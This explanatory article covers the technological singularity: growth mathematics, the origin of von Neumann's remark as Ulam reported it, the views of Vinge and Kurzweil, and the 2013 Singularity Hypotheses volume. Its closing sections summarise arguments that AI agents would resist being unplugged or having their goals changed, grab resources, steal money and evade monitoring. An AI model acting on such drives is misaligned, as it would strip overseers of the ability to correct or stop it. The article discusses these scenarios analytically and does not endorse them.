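# The Technological Singularity: Von Neumann's Remark, the Singularity Hypotheses and the Arguments over Self-Improving Machines

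## What a singularity is and how growth can accelerate

A technological singularity is a supposed point at which technical progress becomes so fast, or the minds behind it so much more intelligent than people, that human affairs as people know them come to an end. The word goes back to a sentence about the mathematician John von Neumann that his colleague Stanislaw Ulam published in 1958. It now covers a family of claims called the singularity hypotheses. They all hold that accelerating technology will bring a radical break in human history, but they differ on what accelerates and why. Some concern machines that design better machines, while others concern the long-run growth of population and output or the enhancement of human brains.

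The term "singularity" comes from mathematics and physics, where it has more than one meaning. Each meaning suggests a different picture of the future.

### Singular points in mathematics and physics

The function 1/x equals 10 at x = 0.1 and 1,000 at x = 0.001, and its value keeps growing as x gets closer to zero. At zero it has no value, because division by zero is undefined. Zero is a singular point of the function, which is well behaved everywhere else. MathWorld's *Singularity*, an entry in an online mathematics reference, defines a singularity in general as a point where an equation or surface "blows up or becomes degenerate".

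"Essential singularity" is a narrower term from the study of functions of complex numbers (numbers that may include a multiple of the square root of −1). Mathematicians classify isolated singular points by how the function behaves nearby. Some are trivial gaps, as in x²/x, which has no value at zero but equals x everywhere else, so one can fill the gap with zero. At a pole, such as the one in 1/x at zero, the function's size goes to infinity from every direction. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Essential singular point* defines an essential singular point as one where the function has no limit, finite or infinite.

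The usual example of an essential singularity is e^(1/x) near zero. At x = 0.1 the value is about 22,000, while at x = −0.1 it is about 0.00005. As x approaches zero along the imaginary axis, the value circles endlessly at a constant size. Picard proved that in any neighbourhood of an essential singularity, however small, the function takes every complex value, with at most one exception, infinitely often. The strict mathematical term therefore describes a point near which the function follows no single trend, rather than a very steep climb.

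In physics, the word "singularity" is used mainly in general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity. A spacetime singularity is a breakdown in the geometry of space and time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Singularities and Black Holes* (2009) explains that the most widely accepted criterion for one is the existence of a path that stops short, so that a traveller on it would "run out of world" after a finite time. According to general relativity, a typical black hole has a singularity of this kind at its centre. Around it is the event horizon, a boundary that not even light can escape from within. For a black hole with the mass of the sun, the horizon is about three kilometres from the centre.

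A black hole's horizon is easy to confuse with its singularity. Someone falling through the horizon notices nothing unusual there, but a distant observer receives her light signals at longer and longer intervals and never sees her cross. When writers on technology claim that nobody can see past the singularity, the horizon is the better analogy.

Physicists also use "essential singularity" in their own sense. Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, contrasts it with a coordinate singularity, an infinity that comes only from the coordinates chosen to measure things. Karl Schwarzschild's 1916 description of a black hole contained a singularity at the event horizon, and physicists took decades to establish that a change of coordinates removes it. The singularity at the centre is essential because no change of coordinates removes it.

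Ord applies the distinction to measures of machine ability. Suppose an engineer rates a system by the average number of tasks it attempts per failure. A system that fails one task in ten scores ten, one that fails one in a thousand scores a thousand, and one that never fails scores infinity. Going from a thousand to infinity raises the share of tasks done correctly only from 99.9% to 100%. An infinite score is therefore possible, and a system that reaches it may still be poor at everything outside the test.

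### Exponential, hyperbolic and S-curve growth

Let A be a quantity that grows, such as a population or a measure of computing power, and let dA/dt be the speed at which it grows. Three simple equations cover most of the argument.

Exponential growth follows

dA/dt = kA,

where k is a constant. The speed is proportional to the size, so the percentage rate never changes. The solution is A = A₀e^(kt), with A₀ the starting value. Every doubling takes the same time, and although A has no upper limit, it is finite at every date.

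Hyperbolic growth follows, in its simplest form,

dA/dt = kA².

Here the percentage growth rate is kA, which rises as A rises. The solution is A = A₀/(1 − kA₀t), which goes to infinity as t approaches 1/(kA₀), because the denominator approaches zero. This is a finite-time singularity, and mathematicians classify it as a pole, like the one in 1/x.

S-curve growth, also called logistic growth, follows

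dA/dt = kA(1 − A/L),

where L is a ceiling. The term in brackets is a brake. It is close to 1 while A is small and falls to zero as A approaches L, and the growth is fastest when A has covered half the distance to the ceiling.

Start all three at A = 1 with k = 0.1, and give the S-curve a ceiling of 100:

| Time t | Exponential | Hyperbolic | S-curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1.65 | 2 | 1.64 |
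| 9 | 2.46 | 10 | 2.42 |
| 9.9 | 2.69 | 100 | 2.65 |
| 10 | 2.72 | infinite | 2.67 |
| 20 | 7.39 | no value | 6.95 |
| 50 | 148 | no value | 60 |
| 100 | 22,026 | no value | 99.6 |

All three curves start out growing at 10% per unit of time. The exponential curve doubles every 6.9 units. The hyperbolic curve takes 5 units to double the first time, 2.5 the second and 1.25 the third. Because these times halve at each step and add up to 10, the curve doubles infinitely many times before t = 10. Most of this growth comes near the end: the curve has only doubled by t = 5, reaches ten times its starting value by t = 9, and then grows without limit as t approaches 10.

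Economists often write the equation as dA/dt = kA^r and let r vary. Setting r = 1 gives exponential growth, and any r above 1, not only r = 2, gives a finite-time singularity. With r = 1.1 and the same starting point, A reaches infinity at t = 100 instead of t = 10. Models of AI research use this equation heavily, and much of the dispute over them is about the value of r. Growth can also be faster than exponential without reaching infinity at a fixed date. Ord points out that the equation dA/dt = A log A outruns every exponential and still gives a finite value at every moment.

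### Telling the curves apart early

In the table, the exponential and the S-curve are nearly identical until about t = 10 because the braking term, 1 − A/L, is still close to 1. When A is 2 and the ceiling is 100, for example, the term equals 0.98. Raising the ceiling tenfold, to 1,000, would change the S-curve's value at t = 9 from 2.42 to 2.46. That is a difference of little more than 1%, which the noise in most real data would hide.

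*Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) examines how hard it is to predict an S-curve, or sigmoid, from early data. Such data provide a good deal of information about the growth rate but very little about the ceiling or the turning point. For the textbook logistic curve, three perfectly accurate measurements would in principle determine the whole curve. But nobody knows in advance that a real process will slow in the way the logistic curve does. If growth doesn't slow at all until the quantity reaches half its ceiling, even infinitely many perfect measurements taken before then would not reveal where the ceiling lies. The spread of a new technology could follow this pattern if its first users differ from the majority who come later.

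Forecasts of a plateau can also be unreliable. Sandberg and colleagues found that forecasters who fit S-curves to unfinished growth tend to place the turning point close to the date of the forecast. In 1956 the geologist M. King Hubbert predicted that world oil production would peak between 1985 and 2000. Others have predicted an imminent peak ever since, while production continued to rise. A July 2020 paper projected that COVID-19 infections would eventually total 14.12 million worldwide, but by September 2021 the count was at least ten times that.

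The same ambiguity has turned up in measurements of AI. The evaluation group METR rates AI systems by their time horizon, which is the length, in human working time, of the software tasks that a system completes successfully half the time. GPT-4's is about four minutes. In February, *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) fitted S-curves to METR's data. It dated the turning point for base models to just after September 2024, projected another for reasoning ability in the near future, and forecast a plateau soon afterwards. METR's own plot, which *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) reproduced in October, runs to Claude Mythos in May 2026 and still shows an exponential rise. Three more months of data cannot rule out a ceiling. But the method can be expected to place a turning point near the present whether or not a real one is close.

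### What a formula that reaches infinity can tell us

Hardly anyone expects a real quantity to become infinite. Ord doubts that anyone working on explosive AI growth believes it; researchers expect their model to stop matching reality some time before the predicted date. Growth eventually runs short of energy, materials, data or room for improvement. One formula in Johansen and Sornette's *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* (2001), fitted to population estimates from the year 0 to 1998, gave an infinite population in about 2078. They called that "clearly impossible on a finite Earth" and took the date as a sign of a coming change of regime. Their figures showed that the population's growth rate had already peaked in 1970.

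Physicists are used to this. In most sciences, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, researchers take singular behaviour in a theory as evidence that the theory is inadequate in that region. Newton's formula for gravity gives an infinite result at zero distance from a point mass, and no one concludes that infinite forces exist or throws the formula away. (Whether to treat the singularities of general relativity in the same spirit is a live dispute.)

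A formula that must eventually fail can still be accurate for a long time before it does. Adding a ceiling of 1,000 to the hyperbolic equation in the worked example gives dA/dt = 0.1A²(1 − A/1000). The quantity now reaches 100 at t = 9.95, against 9.90 without the ceiling. It passes 500 at about 10.05 and has nearly levelled off by 10.1. It never becomes infinite, but it still rises nearly a thousandfold, mostly within a single unit of time. The uncapped formula predicts the first hundredfold of that rise almost exactly, and its date for infinity is quite a good warning of the rapid growth.

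That is roughly Ord's defence of such models. A hyperbola that fits for only a short time may still fit over a very large range of sizes, and if it fits better than an equally simple exponential, it also helps to explain why growth is speeding up. The model's practical value depends on where the ceiling lies, which the equation does not specify. A ceiling of 3 instead of 1,000 would leave room for very little explosive growth.

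### Superintelligence and machines that improve machines

Almost every version of the hypothesis includes the idea of a superintelligence, a mind that far surpasses the best human minds in nearly all intellectual work. Even a very strong chess program does not qualify, because it is superior in only one activity. The definition does not specify what the mind is made of or how anyone would reach that level of ability.

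Recursive self-improvement is the process in which people use AI systems to build more capable AI systems, which then do the same work better. Ord uses the term broadly. It applies whether humans still do nearly all the work or none of it, and whether a system rewrites its own files or builds a new system from scratch. It also includes gains that quickly taper off. In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good described a more dramatic outcome, which he called an "intelligence explosion", in which machines design better and better machines until they leave human intelligence far behind. Self-improvement could stall well short of that, and ordinary human research could in principle produce a superintelligence.

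Arguments about the singularity often treat three separate questions as one: whether progress accelerates, whether machines will surpass people, and whether anyone can foresee the result.

Whether growth is accelerating depends on the shape of its curve, which can change with the scale used to measure it. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly on the Elo scale, the standard rating of players. But Elo is logarithmic, with every 400 points multiplying the odds of winning by ten, so the same programs have improved exponentially when measured by those odds. Progress can also be dangerously fast without accelerating. Ord notes that if AI gave research a one-time tenfold speedup, each year would bring a decade of progress, but the shape of the curve would not change.

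Whether machines will exceed human ability is a separate question from whether growth will accelerate. A machine improving slowly and at a constant pace would eventually pass any fixed level of human ability below its own ceiling. Conversely, the world's population grew faster than exponentially for most of recorded history without any thinking machines.

Whether people can foresee what will happen is a separate question from how growth accelerates. A forecaster might know to the month when a growth formula must fail but have no idea what comes next. Another might expect decades of slow, steady progress to end in machines whose decisions no human could anticipate.

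## What von Neumann said and how the term spread

The singularity takes its name from a sentence in an obituary of John von Neumann, whose work ranged from quantum theory and game theory to nuclear weapons and early electronic computers. His friend Stanislaw Ulam, a mathematician at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, wrote the obituary. Ulam (1958), in *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, recalled that "one conversation centered on the ever accelerating progress of technology" and on changes in the way people live. He wrote that this "gives the appearance of approaching some essential singularity in the history of the race", a point "beyond which human affairs, as we know them, could not continue". The sentence does not mention machines, and Ulam did not use the phrase "technological singularity".

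### Ulam's sentence

The wording is Ulam's. He put no quotation marks around it, although the previous sentence ends with a direct quotation from von Neumann. He didn't say where the conversation took place, or when in their friendship of some 25 years, and he didn't name the other speaker, who was probably Ulam himself. Elsewhere in the obituary he is more specific, writing that von Neumann "mentioned to me" a belief about ageing mathematicians, or "I remember a discussion in Los Alamos".

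It is also unclear which of the two men chose the word "singularity". Von Neumann is a good candidate, since Ulam describes him as fond of commenting on history and society in mathematical language. But Ulam wrote that way too. On the next page he says that von Neumann's knowledge of history shaped his view of the future through "a sort of analytic continuation". In mathematics, analytic continuation extends a function beyond the region where its original formula works, and an essential singularity is a point that no such extension can include. Both metaphors come from the same branch of mathematics, and since Ulam uses "analytic continuation" in his own voice, he may have supplied "singularity" as well.

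The letters of Oppenheimer and Ulam (1958), held in the archives of the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, include a draft that Ulam sent to Robert Oppenheimer, the institute's director, on 30 December 1957. Ulam explained that he had written it in haste and asked what to omit or add. Oppenheimer answered that he "would not change a word". Ulam still changed quite a few words before publication, replacing "divination" of new truths with "intuition" and "analytic prolongation" with "analytic continuation", but he left the singularity sentence as it was. The sentence was therefore Ulam's own wording rather than an editor's, and he wrote it within eleven months of von Neumann's death, though the drafts don't show how well he remembered the conversation.

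People who quote the sentence usually leave out its context. Just before it, Ulam explains that von Neumann thought mathematicians judge their work partly by aesthetic standards. Von Neumann worried that civilisation might stop valuing abstract science and that "entirely different things may occupy the human mind in the future". The singularity sentence follows in the same paragraph. If Ulam meant to connect the two remarks, the human affairs that could not continue include the pursuit of pure mathematics, and the break is partly a change in what people care about. In the future von Neumann worried about, human minds still exist but are occupied with other things. But Ulam may just have recorded two separate memories one after the other.

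### How a report became a quotation

Vernor Vinge, the mathematician and science-fiction writer who did most to spread the term, was fairly careful with Ulam's sentence. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) quoted it in full and wrote that Ulam had "paraphrased" von Neumann. But he added that von Neumann "even uses the term singularity", which Ulam's paraphrase can't establish.

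Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and writer on technology, made larger changes. In *The Six Epochs*, the first chapter of *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) wrote that von Neumann "was quoted as saying" the words in the 1950s. He cut the opening, "One conversation centered on", which marks the sentence as a summary. He also replaced the mention of changes in human life with an ellipsis, leaving a statement about technology alone. Kurzweil then credited von Neumann with observing that progress is exponential, but Ulam wrote only "ever accelerating" and gave no rate, and an exponential curve has no singularity at any date.

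Other accounts depart from Ulam's. Prasad (2019), in *Nicolas de Condorcet and the First Intelligence Explosion Hypothesis*, describes von Neumann as "quoted as claiming" that progress was approaching a "mathematical singularity". Singularity Weblog's *John von Neumann and the Original Vision of the Technological Singularity* says he warned of a "looming event horizon", an image Ulam did not use. Computerwoche's *QuickStudy*, a trade-press explainer, dates the conversation to 1958, a year after von Neumann died.

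Smith points out in *One-a-Day Comments on AI Quotes in Forbes* that *Forbes* made the same mistake about the date, listing the words as a 1958 quotation from von Neumann. *Forbes* also dropped Ulam's "which" and changed "gives" to "give", turning half of a sentence about a conversation into a complete statement. Readers who see the words in this form have no reason to suspect that they come from Ulam's account of what von Neumann said.

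### What von Neumann published himself

Von Neumann set out his own views in a 1955 essay, *Can We Survive Technology?*, written while he was a member of the US Atomic Energy Commission. He described a crisis that he expected to grow until at least 1980.

Von Neumann's argument starts from the size of the earth. He thought faster technology had mostly extended activities over larger areas rather than making them happen sooner, because human reaction times and habits set the pace of most activities. With better engines and telegraphs, an army or a company did bigger things in the same time. The world could absorb the strain while there was new territory to spread into and small states could combine into larger ones. By the middle of the twentieth century, the expansion was running into the limits of the planet.

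He also argued that the world's political units were too small for its weapons. By 1940, even the larger countries of continental western Europe could not survive a major military setback. Nuclear weapons extended the problem to every country, because an attack could now succeed before any defender could prepare a response. Soon, he predicted, existing nations would be as unstable in war as a country the size of Manhattan would have been against the weapons of 1900.

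Most of his examples concern physical power over the world. He thought that nuclear reactors might make energy free within a few decades, which has not happened. He gave most attention to the climate. He noted that carbon dioxide from coal and oil might already have warmed the world by about one degree Fahrenheit, and that the last Ice Age was only fifteen degrees colder than the present. He thought people could melt ice fields by spreading thin layers of coloured matter over them, which would alter the weather of whole regions at a cost comparable to building a railway system. Any country that learned to improve its own climate would also learn to damage someone else's. He suggested that the troubles of 1955 might look simple once global climate control became possible.

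Little more than one of the sixteen pages is about automation. Von Neumann described computers with up to 10,000 vacuum tubes, carrying out millions of "preplanned actions" a second with only a few errors a day or week. He expected them to control industrial processes and help with economic planning. He called progress in control and communication "explosive" but did not suggest that the machines would come to think better than their owners.

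Von Neumann rejected banning dangerous technologies. He thought useful and harmful techniques were too closely related to be kept apart for long, and that even military secrecy worked for only about five years. A ban would also have to cover the whole world, and an authority strong enough to enforce it could exist only if nations had already solved the problem that made the ban necessary. He would have preferred to abolish war, but doubted that fear of destruction would be enough to end it. He concluded that people would have to rely on "a long sequence of small, correct decisions", new political institutions, and the human qualities of patience, flexibility and intelligence.

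The essay has much in common with the conversation Ulam reported. In it, von Neumann argues that technology is speeding up, that the old arrangements cannot last, and that "nobody can say" what will replace them. If he did speak of a singularity, he probably meant something like this. The essay does not support reading him as a forecaster of superintelligence, because people make all the decisions in it and the argument depends on human reaction times staying fixed. A machine that could think and act much faster than a person would remove that limit, but he does not consider the possibility.

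The best case for the other reading comes from elsewhere in his work. In *Defense in Atomic War*, a lecture reprinted with the essay, von Neumann estimated that the capacity of computing machines had nearly doubled every year since 1945, or a thousandfold increase in ten years. Later singularity writers relied on this kind of trend, though von Neumann was discussing the use of computers in ballistics and missile guidance. In a 1948 lecture on automata (abstract self-operating machines), he had argued that machines above a certain level of complexity could build others more complex than themselves. The LessWrong article *The best answer to the question, "Will computers ever be as smart as humans?"* repeats a story that he woke one night in early 1945 and told his wife Klári that "what we are creating now is a monster" that would change history.

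So von Neumann had several parts of the idea. But complexity is not the same as intelligence, and the story about the monster fits the atomic bomb, or computers as tools for building it, at least as well as it fits a thinking machine. Ulam was wary of von Neumann's predictions. He recalled that von Neumann's forecasts before and during the Second World War were "amazingly correct", but that after the war von Neumann had expected an almost immediate calamity that never came.

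### Vinge's singularity and Kurzweil's

The modern use of the word begins with Vinge. The earliest example in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction is from a short piece he wrote for *Omni* magazine in January 1983, which he calls "my first in-print fling at the Singularity" in *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*. In 2001 he recalled that he had first used "technological singularity" on a scientific panel in 1982.

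In *Omni* he predicted that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own, and that history would then reach "a kind of singularity", as impenetrable as the centre of a black hole. He was thinking partly as a writer. He complained that a story set more than a century ahead now needed a nuclear war in between to hold back progress and keep the world intelligible.

Vinge's image of a singularity came from physics and may have owed nothing to von Neumann. Vinge said in 2001 that when NASA asked him for a talk, a decade after the panel, he wrote an essay in which he "also tried to look at precursors", and there he discussed Ulam's sentence. He could have read the obituary years earlier, but he doesn't say in his account that he took the word from it. The two men may have come up with the term independently, although the usual story is that von Neumann coined it and Vinge popularised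 it.

In the 1993 essay, Vinge distinguished his idea from von Neumann's, writing that von Neumann seemed to be "still thinking of normal progress", whereas for Vinge "the superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity". He listed four ways to reach superhuman intelligence: intelligent computers, large networks that "wake up" together with their users, very close links between people and machines, and biological improvement of the brain. Greater intelligence would then speed up progress, including progress towards still greater intelligence. Here he quoted I. J. Good's 1965 argument about machines that design better machines. Vinge expected that without superhuman minds there would be only a glut of inventions that society never properly absorbed.

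In 2001 Vinge compared his view with von Neumann's more precisely. He said they both foresaw a situation that nobody could know in advance, but von Neumann attributed it to advanced technology in general, while Vinge attributed it to the creation of something smarter than people. Von Neumann's 1955 essay supports this reading. The crisis he described there would not count as a singularity by Vinge's definition, even if it destroyed civilisation.

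Other writers soon blurred the distinction. The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction quotes a 1989 story by Marc Stiegler in which the singularity is a time when change comes so fast that trying to keep up overwhelms people. That definition credits Vinge, whose name it garbles, but it omits his superhuman minds and is close to Ulam's sentence. The idea was also reaching people outside science fiction. In the winter of 1993, *Whole Earth Review* printed a version of the NASA essay, *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), which included a full reference to the obituary. The first book-length nonfiction treatment listed in the Encyclopedia of Science Fiction is Damien Broderick's *The Spike* (1997).

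Kurzweil's 2005 book gave the word a third meaning. His singularity is a period, rather than a point, in which technological change is so fast and deep that it transforms human life irreversibly. He attributes it to a general exponential trend in technology. Superhuman machine intelligence is part of his account, but he expects people to merge with the machines. He calls the resulting world "still human", whereas in Vinge's account the human era ends.

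Kurzweil also gave up the mathematical meaning. He wrote that growth rates would "still be finite" and that history would appear to rupture only to people who had not enhanced themselves. In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), he called the word a metaphor, chosen because people at their present level of intelligence cannot comprehend such a radical shift. He expects them to enhance their minds quickly enough to adapt as it happens. Of the three men, only Vinge made superhuman intelligence the defining feature.

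### Precursors before 1958

Several people described parts of the idea earlier. Prasad makes the boldest claim, crediting the eighteenth-century French mathematician Nicolas de Condorcet with the first mathematical model of an intelligence explosion.

The mathematics is Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785. Suppose each member of a group independently judges whether a statement is true, with the same chance p, greater than one half, of being right. As the group grows, the chance that its majority is right approaches 1. With p = 0.6, the majority in a group of 11 is right about 75% of the time, and in a group of 101 about 98%. Prasad combines this with a feedback loop from Condorcet's thought. Better collective judgement improves education, which raises p. It also improves health and technology, which increases the population and so enlarges the group. Both changes make the next round of collective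 judgements more accurate.

Condorcet believed that progress was accelerating. He observed that a student leaving school in the 1790s could know more mathematics than Newton had, and he predicted that human lifespans would go on lengthening for ever and that education might even improve the body. But the theorem does not model an explosion. It has no time variable, so it cannot show anything speeding up, and a probability levels off at 1. Prasad calls this limit "Condorcet's singularity", although the curve flattens instead of going to infinity. Prasad's claim that Condorcet came first also relies on a very broad definition of the hypothesis, which counts any radical change in humanity through accelerating knowledge. Condorcet would not qualify under a definition that requires machines that improve machines.

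In 1863 the English novelist Samuel Butler predicted a time when "the machines will hold the real supremacy over the world and its inhabitants". He developed the idea in "The Book of the Machines", part of his 1872 novel *Erewhon*. He was thinking of Darwin's theory of evolution, published a few years before his prediction. But he expected people to become the inferior race gradually, "in the course of ages", rather than through a sudden break.

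The sudden break appears in the pulp magazine story *The Last Evolution* (Campbell, 1932), in which the last thinking machine of its type tells how humanity died out. As Boing Boing's *In 1932, John W. Campbell imagined machines outliving humanity* recounts, people build machines that think and work independently, and then sink into idleness. When aliens invade, the machines evolve in a single night until they can out-engineer the invaders, because "the machine can evolve, change far more swiftly than life". The history *Robot Evolution and the Fate of Humanity* places the story in a line of fiction that runs from Butler through George Eliot to S. Fowler Wright's *Automata* of 1929. Campbell's night of evolution closely resembles the later idea of an intelligence explosion, but he was writing fiction and did not need to argue that it could happen.

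Von Neumann did not predict that machines would surpass people in the writings that people usually cite, but Alan Turing did in a 1951 talk called *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*. Turing said that once machines began to think, they would soon outstrip human powers. They would not die, and they could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. He said people should expect the machines to take control at some stage, and he mentioned Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon*. He did not describe machines redesigning themselves, the step that Good added in 1965.

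## The hypotheses in the 2013 volume

By 2005 "singularity" had at least three meanings, and people who argued about it were often arguing about different things. Eden, Moor and colleagues (2013) wanted to turn it into a "coherent and falsifiable conjecture". For *Singularity Hypotheses*, they invited computer scientists, philosophers, biologists, economists and others to write peer-reviewed essays supporting or challenging one or more hypotheses about the singularity. Amnon Eden was a computer scientist at the University of Essex, and his co-editors James Moor, Johnny Søraker and Eric Steinhart worked in philosophy departments.

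### Four parts and 21 replies

The book has an overview chapter followed by 19 essays in four parts. The four essays in Part I argue that machine superintelligence is likely. Part II has five essays on what such machines would value and how people might influence that. Part III is about superintelligent descendants of human beings, whether biologically enhanced or copied into computers. Part IV has six essays by sceptics.

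The editors printed 21 short commentaries with 17 of the essays and often chose opponents to write them. Ray Kurzweil answers the forecaster Theodore Modis, who thinks the singularity cannot happen, and Vernor Vinge answers three of the sceptical chapters. Only the essays by Roman Yampolskiy and Joshua Fox and by David Roden have no reply.

An earlier contents list on Steinhart's website gives the title in the singular, as *The Singularity Hypothesis*. The plural suits the book better because its contributors discussed more than one claim.

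### What a hypothesis has to specify

Three of the editors and the philosopher David Pearce open the book with an overview that distinguishes two scenarios (Eden, Steinhart and colleagues, 2012). In the first, software minds improve themselves in cycles, and each generation takes less time to arrive than the one before. In the second, people raise their own mental abilities until a posthuman race emerges. Supporters of the second scenario disagree about whether posthumans would keep a biological core or run as emulations of human brains.

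The overview also sets out an "Argument from Acceleration", which many advocates rely on:

1. Technological progress has been accelerating for a long time.
2. There are good reasons to expect the acceleration to continue for at least several more decades.
3. If it does, technology will radically transform human bodies, minds, societies and economies.
4. So the transformation is likely.

Most critics attack the second premise. Modis expects progress to level off, and the philosophers Alessio Plebe and Pietro Perconti think it is already slowing. Others see the third premise as an apocalyptic fantasy expressed in technical language. The argument also includes no premise about minds that surpass the human one. It supports the kind of crisis that von Neumann described in 1955, but Vinge's singularity requires a further premise about intelligence.

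The overview uses two conditions, acceleration and discontinuity, to decide which manuscripts were about a singularity at all. They identify the topic but do not show that any version of the hypothesis is true. They are also broad. Some contributors measure acceleration by computations per second per dollar, others by economic output or the flow of energy through a system. Some expect the discontinuity to take hours, and others years. The astrophysicist Eric Chaisson accepts the acceleration but denies that the next step will matter more than earlier ones in the history of the cosmos.

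The editors therefore put 15 questions to their contributors. Several of them ask for things that any testable version would have to supply:

- the quantity that is accelerating, and a reliable way to measure it
- the conditions that would set off a runaway process, and how likely they are
- whether the break is sudden, as when water freezes, or a long wave of social change
- the evidence that would confirm or refute the claim

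Eden and colleagues did not tabulate the answers, so readers have to work out for themselves how far each essay meets the standard.

The overview's short history includes a version that did meet it. In 1904 the American writer Henry Adams proposed a law of acceleration, with coal consumption as his measure of progress. In 1909 he drew history as a curve approaching a vertical line, and his formulas put the singularity at about 2025. Eden and colleagues called this date remarkably close to modern forecasts. It has now passed without anything that Adams's curve would count as infinite. (The same chapter also quotes Ulam's sentence as von Neumann's own words.)

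They end with the difficulty that people respond to predictions, and in doing so sometimes bring about or prevent the events predicted. Adams did not face this difficulty, since few people acted on his forecast. If governments took the idea of an intelligence explosion seriously enough to stop anyone from building self-improving machines, there would be no explosion, and we could not tell from its absence whether the hypothesis had been right.

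### Yudkowsky's three schools

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote a chapter in Part II, had already sorted the claims differently in a 2007 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He grouped them by the argument each depends on and found three schools, each with a modest core claim and a strong one.

The first is *accelerating change*, which he associated with Kurzweil. Its core claim is that technology feeds on itself, so the future will bring more change than people expect from what they have already seen. The strong claim is that progress follows smooth curves, usually exponential, so forecasters can predict when new technologies, including AI, will arrive.

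Vinge's *event horizon* school holds that human brains have produced all progress so far, so a world with better minds will differ in kind from any before it. In the strong version, the future is completely unpredictable once such minds exist. Yudkowsky illustrated this with IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, whose moves could be predicted only by someone who played as well as it did.

The third school, *intelligence explosion*, includes I. J. Good and Yudkowsky himself. Intelligence creates technology, so technology that improves intelligence creates a feedback loop. The strong claim is that this loop resembles a nuclear chain reaction, in which each improvement triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size. If the average is 0.9, a single improvement leads to a total of ten, including itself, before the process dies out. If it is 1.1, each round is 10% larger than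 the last, and growth continues until something outside the process stops it.

Yudkowsky mainly argued that the core claims support one another but the strong claims conflict. His example was a forecaster who extends Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, to 2099. Suppose machines pass human intelligence in 2029 and each doubling takes two years. The transistor count would then double 35 more times by 2099, to about 34 billion times its 2029 level. Someone who holds the strong intelligence explosion view should reject that figure as far too low. If the new minds do design work a thousand times faster than people, and nothing else delays them, they will finish those 70 years of work in under four weeks. Someone who holds the strong event horizon view should reject any figure, because on that view nobody can know whether such minds would make chips at all.

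A more careful forecaster could avoid the contradiction by using the curve to predict when the first superhuman machine will arrive and saying nothing about what follows. The contradiction arises only when someone extends the curve into the period when people no longer do the work that produced it.

The three schools also don't match the editors' two scenarios. Yudkowsky's example of a feedback loop is people with brain-computer interfaces who design better interfaces, which Eden and colleagues would classify as enhanced humans. The table below combines the two schemes and adds a version from Alvin and Heidi Toffler, who wrote in 1970 that output in advanced societies was doubling every 15 years and that the doubling times were shrinking.

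| Hypothesis | What accelerates | Cause | Is a break expected? | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technology in general, such as computing per dollar | Each advance provides tools for the next | In human life, though the curve stays smooth | Broad measures level off, or predicted dates pass |
| Accelerating output | Production of goods and services | Knowledge replaces factories as the main source of wealth | Yes, on the scale of the shift to civilisation | Doubling times stop shrinking |
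| Event horizon | Nothing has to | People create minds better than their own | Yes, in what anyone can foresee | Forecasts of what superhuman minds do turn out well |
| Intelligence explosion | The ability of machines | Better machines design better machines | Yes, within hours or years | Machines do the research, but each gain leads to smaller ones |
| Posthuman superintelligence | Human mental ability | Enhancement or emulation of brains | Yes, as posthumans replace present humans | Enhancements stay small, or emulations fail to behave like the brains they copy |

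The event horizon is the hardest of these to test, because the evidence can only arrive after superhuman minds exist.

### Machines that never have enough

Part II contains most of the book's discussion of what the machines produced by an intelligence explosion would try to do, but the most alarming answer comes from the computer scientist Itamar Arel in Part I. He expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with human-level ability across many kinds of problem, to come from two techniques. Deep learning would let it recognise patterns in what it observes, and reinforcement learning would let it discover which actions bring rewards.

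Arel's agent compares each reward, r, with a running average of past rewards, ρ. It chooses actions to maximise the expected total of the differences:

Q = E[Σ(r_k − ρ_k)], where ρ_k = (1 − α)ρ_(k−1) + αr_k.

The constant α, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly the agent's expectations adjust. If α = 0.1 and the reward rises from 1 to 2 and stays there, the first reward of 2 exceeds the updated average by 0.9, the tenth by 0.35, and the twentieth by 0.12. The agent has got used to the higher reward, as people do, and only another rise would increase the excess again. Arel concluded that such a system would always strive for more, come to see people as obstacles, and inevitably endanger them.

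His formula supports "always" only if rewards can rise without limit. In the example the surpluses add up to 9, and in general their total is (1 − α)/α times the overall rise in the running average. If rewards have a maximum, so does this total, and an agent already receiving the maximum has nothing left to gain. The danger remains, though, because any fall in reward would count as a loss, so the agent would still have a reason to defend its supply.

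Arel suggested capping the system's memory and computing power and educating the public, though he doubted that every government would obey a ban on superintelligent machines. *Singularity Hypotheses* (2013), Bayesian Investor's review of the book, found both remedies weak. A capped system might do its thinking on other computers, and if the danger is real, it is not clear why education should aim to reduce people's fear.

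The computer scientist William Rapaport wrote the printed reply, "Can't we just talk?" He pointed out that people also try to maximise their own wellbeing and have found ways to live with one another. He argued that any machine that deserves to be called generally intelligent must understand language and be able to reason, so people could negotiate with it.

Yampolskiy and Fox's chapter gives a reason to doubt this. A machine far more powerful than people would need nothing from them in exchange for good behaviour, and could evade their monitoring and resist punishment. Rapaport's solution looks more promising for machines near the human level, which still have something to gain from a bargain.

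### Why a chess robot might rob a bank

Arel's argument concerns one design, but Steve Omohundro, who ran a software company called Self-Aware Systems, argued that almost any goal would produce similar problems. His agents are rational in the economist's sense. Each agent uses a utility function to score possible outcomes and takes the action with the highest expected score.

He imagined a robot with the single goal of winning many chess games against good opponents. The robot can't play chess if it is unplugged, so it has a reason to prevent anyone from unplugging it. If its owners added draughts to its goals, it would play less chess, so it has a reason to resist that as well. It would benefit from better code and from other people's computers. It could use money to buy chess books and tuition, and nothing in its goal counts against stealing that money. All of these aims follow from the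 goal of winning at chess, even though nobody programmed them into the robot.

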